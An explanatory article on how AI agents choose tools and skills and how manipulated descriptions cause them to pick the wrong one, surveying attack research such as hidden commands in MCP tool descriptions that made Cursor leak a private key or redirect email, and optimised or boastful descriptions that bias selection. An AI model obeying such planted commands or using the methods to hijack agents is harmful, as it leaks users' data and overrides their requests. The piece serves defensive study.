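# How manipulated tool and skill descriptions make AI agents use the wrong capability

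## How does an agent decide which tool or skill to use?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by writing text and taking actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or booking a flight. The model acts through capabilities connected to it. Some of these are tools, which are single operations such as a weather lookup. Others are skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and often code that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. An agent may have access to thousands of tools or skills, and for each request it must decide which to use, if any. It decides largely by reading short descriptions written by the people who built the capabilities. A description that claims too much can make the agent use a capability for requests it was never meant to handle. Such overclaiming is often just careless writing, but when someone does it on purpose,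 it is applicability poisoning.

### From a question to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent for the current weather in New York. The agent's developer has connected it to a weather service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard that outside programs, called servers, use to offer tools to agents. MCP is very widely used. In July 2026, the project that maintains it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

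The exchange follows the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). First the client, the component of the agent that communicates with servers, requests a list of tools from the weather server, and the server returns a definition of each. In the specification's example, the tool has the name get_weather, the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, a city name or zip code. The name, description and input schema (the formal list of inputs and their types) make up the tool's metadata. The agent software puts this metadata alongside the question in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The model then writes a call to get_weather with New York as the location, the client passes the call to the server, and the server returns the temperature and sky conditions, which the model uses to write its answer.

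No step in this sequence separately tests whether the tool fits the question. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends that a human be able to refuse a call, and developers can restrict the model's choice further. The default setting in Anthropic's *Define tools* lets Claude, Anthropic's family of models, decide whether to call a tool. Other settings require it to call at least one tool, require a particular tool, or forbid tools. The default allows abstention, which means using no capability when none fits. A model that is required to call a tool will pick the least bad candidate even if every candidate is wrong. The same guidance calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks developers to state when a tool should and shouldn't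 be used.

MCP's rules require clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client can discard the annotations and the tool will still work, but without the name and description, the model would have almost no basis for choosing a tool.

### Skills and progressive disclosure

A skill holds far more text than a tool definition. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format, and the company made it an open standard in December 2025. OpenAI's coding agent Codex now builds on it too. A skill is a folder that contains a SKILL.md file. The top of that file gives a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body of the file contains the instructions, written in ordinary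 prose. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents.

Loading every skill in full would take up too much of the context, so agents load skills in stages, a design known as progressive disclosure. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes three stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, roughly 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the word fragments that models process). When it activates a skill, it loads the body, ideally under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's remaining files only when the task requires them.

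Anthropic gives the example of a PDF skill. When a user asks Claude to fill in a form, the context contains the general instructions, the metadata of every installed skill and the user's message. Claude judges the PDF skill relevant and reads its SKILL.md, which refers to another file on forms. Claude reads that file too, then fills in the form. Because Claude reads a skill's instructions only after choosing the skill, it has already activated the skill by the time it can find out whether the instructions are about something else.

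The description therefore largely determines whether an agent uses a skill. In a guide for skill authors, Agent Skills says the description "carries the entire burden of triggering", which is slightly too strong because the task also matters. According to the same guide, agents tend to consult skills only for work they can't easily do alone, so a plain request to read a PDF may not trigger the PDF skill, no matter how well the description matches.

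Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, a user can call a skill by name, or Codex can choose one when the task matches its description. An author or user can turn off automatic selection for a given skill, which then runs only on explicit request. OpenAI also caps the initial list of skills at about 2% of the context window. When a user has installed many skills, Codex shortens the descriptions first and may then leave some skills off the list. The model may therefore be choosing based on only part of a description, so OpenAI advises authors to put the main use and the trigger words first.

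### Searching a large library

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of five common servers, with 58 tools in total, whose metadata takes up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Claude also becomes less accurate at picking the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are available, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. Large systems therefore choose tools in two steps. The first, retrieval, searches the library for a short list of candidates, and in the second, selection, the model picks from that list. Systems with small libraries skip retrieval. Anthropic notes that with fewer than about ten tools, loading them all at the start is typically faster.

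Many retrieval systems rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual measure of closeness between two arrows u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

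where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the arrow's length. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind. Suppose a user wants to know which figures in a PDF report disagree with a spreadsheet, and the library contains a skill called pdf-excel-diff, described as comparing a PDF against an Excel file and flagging cells that differ. The agent writes a search query. SkillSeek turns the query into an embedding of 768 numbers, compares it with the stored embedding of every skill and keeps the 20 skills with the highest cosine similarity. A second, slower model then reads the query together with each candidate's text and reranks the 20. The agent receives the names and descriptions of the top five and can load the full file of any of them.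 SkillSeek embeds each skill's name, description and four tags generated by a language model, but not its body.

Other systems search by keyword. Anthropic's built-in tool search offers pattern matching or BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It searches the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs, and returns up to five tools by default. Studies disagree on how much embeddings improve on keyword search. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) let an agent search 34,198 real skills and rephrase its queries as it went. Its top three results contained 24.1% of the right skills with a keyword tool and 56.8% with an embedding tool. Yang and colleagues used the same collection but measured how well agents completed tasks. Plain BM25 scored 0.420 and the best methods scored 0.442,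 a gap too small to mean much with a single run per setting. For tools, *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that BM25 did about as well as some of the smaller embedding models. Authors can make their tool or skill easier to find under either method, because they choose both the words that keyword search matches and the general meaning that embeddings match.

Search engines sometimes read more than the description. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) reports that SkillRouter, a retrieval system for about 80,000 skills, lost 29 to 44 points of accuracy when its developers removed the skill bodies from the search. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from including the body (the share of right skills in the top five rose from 63.5% to 65.5%), and in SkillSeek, adding the body's first 800 characters slightly lowered task scores. The description therefore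 has less influence on retrieval when a system indexes whole files. But the same author wrote the rest of the file, and the model often sees only the name and description when it selects a skill.

### What the model does with the candidates

Selection is less orderly than retrieval because it follows no formula. Liu and colleagues measured it on SkillsBench, a set of tasks that come with skills written for them. When they made Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, load all the relevant skills, it passed 55.4% of the tasks. When they let the model choose which of the same skills to load, it loaded all of them in 49% of runs and its pass rate fell to 51.2%. With irrelevant skills mixed in, it loaded all the relevant ones in 31% of runs and passed 43.5% of the tasks.

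In these experiments, the agents mostly erred by leaving good skills unused. This helps explain why the Agent Skills guide tells authors to "err on the side of being pushy" and to list situations in which the skill applies even when the user doesn't name the subject. The guide also warns that an overly broad description triggers a skill when it shouldn't, and proposes tests for this. But an honest author whose skill is underused will naturally broaden its description, and a dishonest author's edit would look much the same from the outside.

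### The applicability condition

It helps to have a precise name for the thing that descriptions influence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill formally. An agent works in an environment E. At each moment it receives an observation from a set O (the user's message, an open file, the output of the last command), it has a goal from a set G, and it can take actions from a set A. H stands for the history of its observations and actions so far. A skill is then

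S = (C, π, T, R),

with four components:

- C: O × G → {0,1} is the applicability condition. It takes the present observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits them, 0 if not.
- π: O × H → A ∪ Σ is the policy, the part that does the work. Given the present observation and the history, it yields either an action from A or a call to another skill in the library Σ.
- T: O × H × G → {0,1} is the termination condition, which returns 1 once the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise.
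- R = (name, params, returns) is the interface through which the agent or another program calls the skill: its name, its inputs and the type of result it gives back.

For the PDF skill, C should be 1 when the goal is to fill in a form and the form is a PDF, and 0 when someone asks about the weather. Tools have no C in this scheme because Jiang and colleagues treat them as fixed operations that make no decisions. The agent still has to judge whether a tool suits the situation, and that judgement does for tools what C does for skills.

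Similar ideas appeared earlier in reinforcement learning and classical planning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes "options", which are extended courses of action that can start only from a specified set of states, called the initiation set. Classical planning languages such as STRIPS attach preconditions to every action, and a program can check these preconditions against a symbolic description of the world.

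Few present-day agents have a C as crisp as that. Jiang and colleagues note that implementations often compute a soft score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold. *Search2Skill* (2026), a system in which agents write skills for their own later use, has a fully explicit version. For a question q and a skill s with description d, the score is

score(q, s) = 0.7 · cos(φ(q), φ(d)) + 0.3 · cos(φ(q), φ(q′)),

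where φ turns text into an embedding and q′ is the question from which the agent first derived the skill. The description d consists of the skill's name and a field called "use_when". The system keeps the three best-scoring skills and drops any that score below 0.50. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on d. If a description reaches a cosine of 0.72 with the question, the first term alone comes to 0.504, enough to pass the threshold even if the original question has nothing to do with the new one. The skill would still have to rank in the top three, and the agent would still have to activate it.

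More often, nobody writes C down. The SKILL.md format has no field for a condition that a program could evaluate. In instructions quoted by Willison (2025), Codex tells its model to rely on the description as the "primary trigger signal" when deciding whether a skill applies, and to ask the user a brief question if in doubt. C is then whatever the model concludes when it compares the description with the request. It can differ between agents. Liu and colleagues saw Claude load at least one of the purpose-written skills in 62% of runs, while Kimi K2.5, running in different agent software, did so in 86%. An author who rewrites the description also changes C, even if the skill's behaviour, π, stays the same.

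### Who writes the description

Agents increasingly get tools and skills made by strangers from registries, which are public or company catalogues. The official MCP Registry, a central store of metadata about public servers, listed just over 23,700 servers in August 2026, according to StackOne's *The MCP Registry*. ClawHub, a community registry of skills for the agent framework OpenClaw, passed 10,700 skills within weeks of opening, according to Jiang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cite a crawl that found 238,180 public skills across the major platforms.

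These catalogues largely contain what authors chose to write. Model Context Protocol (2025), announcing its registry, described the entries as "self-reported information" and left moderation partly to community members who flag spam or malicious code. The validation tool for the Agent Skills format checks that the top of a SKILL.md file is well formed and follows the naming rules. A description that promises help with every document would pass if it kept to 1,024 characters. Jiang and colleagues name metadata poisoning as the main risk of progressive disclosure. The risk arises because the agent judges a capability's relevance by reading text from its author, who may well want the capability used as often as possible.

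## What does it mean to poison an applicability condition?

Jiang and colleagues list "applicability condition poisoning" among six threats to agents that use skills. They define it as an attacker manipulating the input to C, the applicability condition, so that C returns 1 "universally" for a malicious or inappropriate skill, which then activates in contexts where it shouldn't. The paper's project page has figures that the February 2026 text lacks, which suggests a revision, but the page still gives the preprint as the citation and lists the threat under the same name.

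An attacker doesn't need a skill to activate "universally". Users would soon remove a skill that activated on every request, and an attacker who is after tax records gains nothing when the skill runs during a question about the weather. The workable part of the definition is the mismatch between the condition and the skill's real purpose. Let C*(o, g) be the value that this purpose would justify, given the observation o and the goal g. The condition is overbroad wherever C(o, g) = 1 and C*(o, g) = 0, and anyone who deliberately causes this has poisoned it. Jiang and colleagues rate the threat as medium severity, below code injection (high) and malicious packages in marketplaces (critical), though these ratings are a matter of judgement.

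### Changing the description or changing the situation

Jiang and colleagues name two routes, the more familiar of which is to alter the metadata. For example, a hypothetical skill converts recipe quantities from cups to grams, and its description covers only that task. Its author then rewrites the description to cover any question involving numbers. When a user asks about mortgage payments, the model compares the request with the new description and loads the recipe skill. The rewrite changes C itself but not the observation or the goal, so the phrase "input to C" fits only if the description counts as an input.

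*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) does count it. The paper writes the decision to use a skill as r(q, m), where q is the user's request and m is the skill's name and description, and concludes that the skill's author controls both inputs. This overstates the author's control, because q comes from the user.

The attacker's other option is to leave the description alone and change what the agent observes so that it meets a condition that was already too loose. This is easiest to see where a program evaluates the condition. *ReSkill* (2026), a method for training agents by reinforcement learning while they build up skills, gives every skill an explicit trigger. Some triggers fire at every step, some only at the start of a task, and some when the agent's previous action matches a text pattern, such as any search. These are ordinary design choices, and general strategic advice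 may well belong in every step. But if a skill loads after any search, anyone who can get the agent to search can also get it to load the skill.

Suppose an accounting skill activates whenever the working folder contains a file with "invoice" in its name. A stranger emails such a file, the agent saves it, and the skill activates in the middle of an unrelated job. An outsider can therefore exploit an honest author's loose condition without editing the skill, whereas poisoning the metadata requires control over the capability's own text.

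Jiang and colleagues give a real example of the metadata route but not of the environment route. In the ClawHavoc campaign, malicious skills on the ClawHub registry had broad descriptions that helped them activate across many kinds of task.

Two other threats on their list are easy to confuse with this one. In a "confused deputy" attack, a web page or document contains instructions that push the agent to misuse a legitimate, privileged skill. The environment route needs no instructions, since the file name in the accounting example merely satisfies a test. "Poisoned skill retrieval" means crafting metadata so that a malicious skill appears in the search results. The model may still not select that skill, in which case it never activates. A single rewritten description can make a skill more likely to be both retrieved and selected.

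### The requests a capability should serve

The requests that activate a capability may not match the requests its purpose covers. A missed opportunity is a request that the purpose covers but that does not activate the capability. A false activation is a request that activates the capability but falls outside its purpose.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, define their attack with the same comparison, applied to a single behaviour inside a skill. They write Γ* for the contexts in which the behaviour is valid and Γ̂ for the contexts in which the poisoned skill applies it. The attacker wants the skill to retain the behaviour and also wants

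Γ̂ \ Γ* ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one context lies in Γ̂ but outside Γ*. As a definition this works, but as a measure it is too easy to meet. Almost any description written in ordinary prose will admit one odd request that it shouldn't, so one also has to know how many such requests there are.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) gives a skill six components, two of which Jiang and colleagues merge into C. The activation condition determines whether the skill enters the agent's active memory. The applicability constraints include what must hold in the environment for the skill to work. Under this scheme, a skill can have accurate constraints and still activate when they don't hold.

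*SkillAxe* (2026), a system for improving skills written by language models, tries to measure the boundary between the two sets. It describes activation outside a skill's intended scope as a common cause of worse results, even without an attacker. The system extracts the description's phrases about when the skill should and shouldn't activate, and turns each phrase into an embedding that also reflects the surrounding sentence. The embedding of "spreadsheet" should be near the activation region in an instruction to create a new spreadsheet, and near the exclusion region in a warning against using the skill for chart images without spreadsheets. If the exclusion phrases are too close to the activation region, the skill gets a low specificity score.

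A method of this kind can find a vague boundary, but it is less suited to finding a clear boundary in the wrong place, because it takes the intended scope from the description. If the recipe skill's author clearly and consistently writes that it covers all arithmetic, the phrases will separate well. To detect the overclaim, someone has to work out the skill's purpose from another source, such as its instructions, its code or the judgement of a person who knows the task. Li and colleagues point out that the skill format has no way to check that the instructions match the description or stay within it.

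### Needless activation, displacement and competition between equals

When an attacker gets a capability chosen more often, any of three things may have happened, each with quite different implications for applicability.

An agent may run a capability when it should have used none. For example, a user asks for a short thank-you note, which the model can write unaided, but the agent loads a translation skill. *SkillJack* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that build their own skills, measured something close to this. In a system called SkillX, the built-in router selected risky skills that triggered the study's proxy for a policy violation on 56.2% of tasks designed for the attack and 20.0% of unrelated, clean tasks. Because these figures count only cases with both a selection and an apparent violation, the router must have selected risky skills on at least a fifth of the clean tasks.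 *SkillJack* cautions against reading the 56.2% figure as the success rate of a precisely targeted exploit.

Displacement is worse for the user in one respect, because the agent gets irrelevant instructions and also goes without the ones it needed. For example, a library might hold one skill for filling in PDF forms and another that only extracts text but whose description covers all work with documents. An agent asked to fill in a form might then pick the text extractor. An experimenter can't show displacement by counting activations alone, because they also have to know which capability the agent would have chosen if the description had been accurate.

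The remaining possibility is that the agent chose the capability over another that would have served equally well. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested this in isolation in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*. They took real skills from ClawHub, made a variant of each by rewriting only its description, and offered an agent both versions for the same task. Across four models, the agents chose the variant in 77.6% of trials on average, where indifference would give 50%. This is a serious problem for anyone who runs a registry, because the favoured version could be malicious. But both skills suited the task, so C should have been 1 for each, and neither activated outside its scope.

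Only needless activation and displacement count as overbreadth. A high selection rate among equally suitable tools or skills is evidence that wording influences models. Applicability poisoning requires that influence, but the influence alone doesn't establish poisoning.

Displacement isn't always easy to distinguish from fair competition. A general document skill might fill in forms passably, while a specialised one does it properly. If the agent picks the general skill, that skill's condition is still true, and the mistake is in how the agent chose between two qualifying skills. Jiang and colleagues observe that current systems have no explicit policy for such conflicts and fall back on embedding similarity or the model's improvised judgement. An experiment on overbreadth therefore has to define in advance which requests are in scope for each capability, and ideally exclude those on which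 reasonable people would disagree.

### An invented example with 1,000 requests

In a hypothetical example, an agent receives 1,000 requests, and a certain skill suits 20 of them. With a narrow description, the skill activates on 18 of those 20 requests and on 5 of the other 980. With a broad description, it activates on all 20 and on 300 of the other 980.

| | Narrow description | Broad description |
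|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests served (of 20) | 18 | 20 |
| Out-of-scope activations (of 980) | 5 | 300 |
| Share of in-scope requests served | 90% | 100% |
| Precision (share of activations that are in scope) | 78% | 6% |
| False activation rate | 0.5% | 31% |

A developer who tests the skill only on the 20 requests it was built for will see 18 successes with the narrow description and 20 with the broad one. The broad one looks better, and the test can't show otherwise because all 300 of its false activations occur on requests the developer never tried. In use, the broad description serves 2 more people who need the skill and activates it on 295 more requests that don't call for it, or about 148 more mistakes for each additional success.

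Adding some out-of-scope requests to the test helps, but the proportions matter. Let p be the share of requests that are in scope, s the share of those on which the skill activates, and f the false activation rate. Then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

In the example, p is 0.02, and the broad description has s = 1 and f = 0.306, which gives a precision of 6%. In a balanced test of 20 in-scope requests and 20 drawn at random from the rest, p would be 0.5. The broad description would then trigger about 6 false activations and have a precision of about 77%, almost the same as the narrow description's precision on the full 1,000 requests. The false activation rate does not depend on p, so it is better for comparing descriptions, provided that the out-of-scope requests resemble those that users actually make.

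Developers have a reason to concentrate on in-scope requests. *Skilldex* (2026), a package manager for skills, scores how well each skill follows the standard format, including the length and specificity of its description. Its stated motive is undertriggering, in which an agent fails to use a skill when it should. The paper states that the score doesn't measure whether a skill works. The score also doesn't measure false activation, and a long, detailed description can still claim too much.

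### Harmless in itself, wrong for the occasion

The recipe skill contains no malicious code and would pass a review that tested it on recipes. It does damage when an agent uses it for a mortgage request, because its instructions take up space in the context and may steer the model towards the wrong method. The definition includes "malicious or inappropriate" skills because a skill can be exactly what its author intended and still be wrong for the request.

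Even a good skill can lower an agent's performance. Jiang and colleagues cite results from the SkillsBench tasks in which skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, but performance fell on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a task where the model already did well alone and the skill gave it conflicting guidance. Jiang and colleagues take this as a reason for a strict C that returns 1 only when the skill would help. This standard is higher than being in scope, since these skills did cover the subject of the tasks.

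*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) examined how runs with skills go wrong. The agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills, and the same label applied to 0.8% of cases without them. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, overlooked a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. The 10.0% is not a false activation rate, because it includes ignored guidance as well as misapplied guidance. But it suggests that agents struggle to judge when a skill applies even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

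Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit the same weakness with material that is correct in its original setting. Their targets are agents that turn their own successful runs into skills. The attacker can't alter the runs, their outputs or the results of checking them. The attacker can, however, choose which runs the agent learns from, 15 in the main experiments, and attach notes to them. The attack has three steps:

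- The attacker picks successful runs in which some behaviour was the right one and made a difference to the output.
- A language model writes a note for each run that credits the success to that behaviour.
- The attacker spreads the selection over several kinds of task, so that the behaviour looks generally useful.

The program that distils the runs into a skill then tends to keep the behaviour and drop the conditions under which it was right.

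The effects varied widely. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 78.57% to 3.81% in one skill-building system and from 80.00% to 57.62% in another. On a test of writing data-analysis code, it fell by about 10 and 18 points. The 95.71% attack success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest of six settings, and the other five range from about 18% to 74%. The notes also mattered more than the emphasis on verified runs would suggest. In one sentence-reasoning setting, the full attack cut accuracy from 94% to 24%, but with only the correct runs and no notes, accuracy was 96%.

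This attack targets a rule inside a skill rather than the skill's public description. One of the two systems loads its skills in advance, so the agent doesn't decide whether to activate them. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a sound behaviour becomes harmful once the conditions on its use are removed, but it can't show how often a broad description would cause an agent to pick the wrong skill.

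### Commands hidden in a description

In a different attack on descriptions, the attacker places commands to the model inside a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user typically doesn't. Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents, made this attack public on 1 April 2025 in its *MCP Security Notification* and called it tool poisoning. The more specific name, hidden-instruction poisoning, distinguishes it from applicability poisoning.

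Invariant Labs ran two experiments on Cursor, an AI coding agent. In one, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden commands to read a configuration file and a private login key and send their contents in an extra input. When the user wanted a sum, Cursor called the tool and sent the contents of both files. The dialog in which the user approved the call didn't show the full input. Cursor correctly judged that the tool was applicable, because the user wanted to add numbers and the tool did that. A test for false activation would therefore have missed the attack.

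In the other experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one again provided an addition tool, whose description this time gave instructions for using the email tool. The user asked Cursor to send an email to a particular person, and Cursor sent it to the attacker's address instead. The attack didn't require a call to the addition tool, because the tool's description was already in the model's context.

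Li and colleagues explain that skills are open to the same attack because every skill's metadata enters the context at startup. Commands in the metadata can affect the agent even if it never activates the skill, whereas commands in the body take effect only after activation. The researchers note that a reviewer who studies the body closely but skims the description has therefore inspected the less consequential part of the file.

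The two kinds of poisoning call for different defences. The email attack would succeed even if an agent had a perfect applicability condition and never activated a capability out of scope. A perfect filter for commands in descriptions would not catch a false claim that a skill handles every kind of document, because that claim contains no command. Invariant Labs also warn of "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. An author could use such a change to broaden a description as easily as to insert commands.

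Security researchers don't all separate hidden instructions from descriptions written to win selection. *The Top 10 Threats Related to Agent Skills* (Didi and Zavodchik, 2026), written for the internet security company Akamai, lists hidden instructions and "skill selection manipulation" as separate threats. It mentions overbroad descriptions that get a skill selected in inappropriate cases under the second. Li and colleagues have no category for overbreadth. They discuss descriptions written to win selection partly as ranking manipulation, alongside inflated download counts, and partly as prompt injection.

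Applicability poisoning can overlap with another attack, used in the Invariant Labs experiments, that places commands in tool metadata. For example, a tool's description might order the model to call it on every request. If the model follows the order, the tool also runs on requests that its purpose doesn't cover, which is applicability poisoning. That is the relevant label when counting outcomes, because the result is a false activation. The choice of defence depends on why the model followed the order. An experimenter could find out by replacing the order with a plain but equally sweeping claim about what the tool does. If false activations largely disappear, the command was causing them, and a filter for commands might help. If they persist, the claim is enough to cause them, and the filter would not fix the problem.

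An attacker can also use a poisoned description to get an agent to read hostile instructions in the body of a skill. Those instructions have no effect until the model selects the skill as relevant based on its description. A broader description makes the agent read them on more requests.

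## Which wording makes a model favour one tool over another?

A poisoned description works only if its wording sways the model. The simplest way to measure this is to leave out retrieval, show the model a short, fixed list of tools, and change only one tool's text. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, nearly always with tools that could all handle the request. Some edits strongly affected which tool the model chose, and a few generic boasts often worked better than text an attacker had refined over many rounds.

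### A tool against an edited copy of itself

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call tools correctly. Each request came with one tool that could answer it. The researchers added a copy of that tool with the same inputs but an edited description, and ran every request twice so that each tool came first once. They counted how often the model called each tool with correct inputs. The table gives the edited tool's use divided by the original's, so 1.0 means the edit made no difference.

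| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective tool and asks for use whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Only claims to be the most effective | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Only asks for use whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Says that someone actively maintains the tool | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Mentions a famous company or person | 1.1 to 1.4 | about 1.0 |
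| Cites large numbers of users or stars | 1.1 to 1.3 | about 1.0 |
| Gives a longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Combines several of these edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The first three rows separate the effect of a command from that of a boastful claim. On both models, the claim alone had a larger effect than the command alone, so a filter that removed every command from a description would leave much of the effect in place.

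The last row compares the edited tool's use with its rival's, so it doesn't show how much the edits increased the tool's own use. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so a tool that came first half the time would average about 47%. Compared with that average, the combined edits raised correct use of the edited tool by about 60%, to 75.6%, and cut its rival's by nearly nine-tenths, to 6.2%. Users would probably have noticed little difference in quality, since GPT-4.1 used at least one tool correctly in 80.6% of cases with the edits and 81.0% without them.

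Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits with one another on ten models, using 658 requests with the tools listed in both orders. Seven were open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. On average, the tool with the boast and the request beat the original by 81.8% to 7.3%. The gap was widest on o4-mini, a reasoning model, which used the edited tool correctly in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. On ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained for tool use, the edited tool won by 65.1% to 18.9%. The effects of other edits depended far more on the model. The remark about maintenance won by 83.8% to 1.7% on o4-mini but made almost no difference on ToolACE-2-8B (41.3% to 40.5%).

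Adding more praise didn't always help. On o4-mini, the combined edits beat the original by only 45.4% to 37.8%, even though they included the boast that had won outright when used alone. The researchers don't explain why.

### Rewriting a description until it wins

A seller can also adjust the wording in response to usage figures. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, automated this for ten everyday tasks, including weather forecasting, email validation and language detection. Each task had five comparable tools from a commercial marketplace and 100 requests. The attacker could change a tool's name and description but not its inputs. The attack has three steps:

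- A language model writes a new name and description for one tool, after reading the rivals' metadata and a sample of the requests.
- The agent handles the 100 requests, with the tools in shuffled order, and the researchers record how often it picks the target tool.
- The writing model receives this percentage and tries again, for ten rounds in all. The version with the highest percentage counts as the result.

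In the main experiments, the same model served as both attacker and agent. For comparison, the researchers also added a fixed suffix to each target tool's description, whatever the task. The suffix was a few generic sentences of praise and urging taken from Faghih and colleagues' combined edit. The table shows how often the agent picked the target, as a percentage averaged over all tasks and tools.

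| Model | No attack | Refined text | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The suffix did better than the refined text on every model except DeepSeek, even though the scoring favoured the refined text by taking its best result from several attempts on the same requests, while the suffix had one attempt. The suffix contains no information about the task, the inputs or competing tools, so its effect can't come from a better description of what the tool does. A seller can get this effect by pasting in praise, without usage figures or optimisation.

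The loop is still useful when the agent paraphrases all descriptions before choosing. On all six models, its text then kept more of its advantage than the suffix did. Sneh and colleagues had told the writing model to produce a bias that would survive rewording, which favours subtle phrasing over blunt phrasing.

The suffix also helps to explain Llama 3.1's low figure, which could mean that Llama writes poor sales copy or that it is hard to influence with sales copy. The suffix was the same for every model and reached only 38.1% on Llama, so Llama must be fairly hard to influence. Tests that gave one model's text to another model's agent also suggest this. DeepSeek picked the target tool about 60% of the time on average, whichever model had written the text, while Gemini and Llama typically picked it 20% to 40% of the time.

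On most models, the first rewrite produced the largest gain. DeepSeek gained up to 20 more points over the remaining rounds. An attacker who saw only the target's usage figures, not the requests or the rival tools, still reached about 60% on DeepSeek.

### Imitating one particular tool

In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) studied an attacker who wants to replace one specific tool. The malicious tool imitates the genuine one, and its description has to look ordinary to a human reader. The researchers wrote only the descriptions and never built harmful tools.

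Their method also rewrites and measures, but it learns more from each failure. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes candidate descriptions. A stand-in agent running Llama-3.3-70B then chooses from a list that contains the genuine tool, the imitation and several other tools. There are four possible outcomes:

- The agent picks the genuine tool, so the attack has failed.
- The agent picks the imitation, and the description joins a set of successful examples.
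- The agent picks some other tool. The writing model then blends the description with an earlier successful one.
- The agent picks no tool, which suggests that the text has drifted away from the task. The writing model uses successful examples to bring it back.

Sneh and colleagues' loop receives one percentage, which doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of failure. Dai and colleagues also give the writing model each description's perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model. They tell the writing model to prefer low values, which usually indicate natural prose.

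With ten tools on the list, Llama-3.3-70B picked the imitation in 88.65% of tests on a benchmark of tools from real MCP servers and 87.94% on MetaTool, an older benchmark. With 20 tools, the figure was 80.14% on both. The same descriptions worked on models that had no part in producing them. GPT-5 picked the imitation in 92.13% and 90.07% of tests on the two benchmarks, and Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, picked it in 75.18% of tests on both.

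Without an attack, Llama-3.3-70B chose the right tool for 81.7% of requests on the first benchmark. If an exact copy of that tool were added and the model had no preference between the two, each would be chosen for about 41% of requests. An earlier method that rewrites descriptions in the style of advertisements reached 43.26%, hardly more than a copy would get. The new method reached 88.65%, which is higher than the 81.7% that the genuine tool got without an attack. The imitation may therefore have been chosen for some requests on which the model would otherwise have picked a wrong tool or none. But the 88.65% and 81.7% come from different sets of requests, so the gap between them is weak evidence.

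The researchers also tested an older attack that directly orders the agent to choose the tool. On GPT-5 it did nearly as well as the new method on MetaTool (88.65%) and somewhat worse on the benchmark of MCP tools (80.85%). On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it reached only 42.55% on the MCP benchmark, compared with 90.78% for the new method. Direct orders therefore work well on some models but aren't necessary. One of the new method's descriptions accurately summarises what the tool does and adds only mild remarks about its reliability and precision. Twenty people ranked sets of descriptions by how suspicious they looked, and placed the new method's text level with the genuine descriptions.

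### Names, inputs and position in the list

Sneh and colleagues rewrote names and descriptions together, so their main results can't show how much the names contributed. In a separate test with two identical tools whose names ended in 1 and 2, Qwen2.5-7B picked the tool ending in 1 in 72.6% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 65.6%, averaged over both orders of the tools. The researchers suspect that the models treat the number as a ranking.

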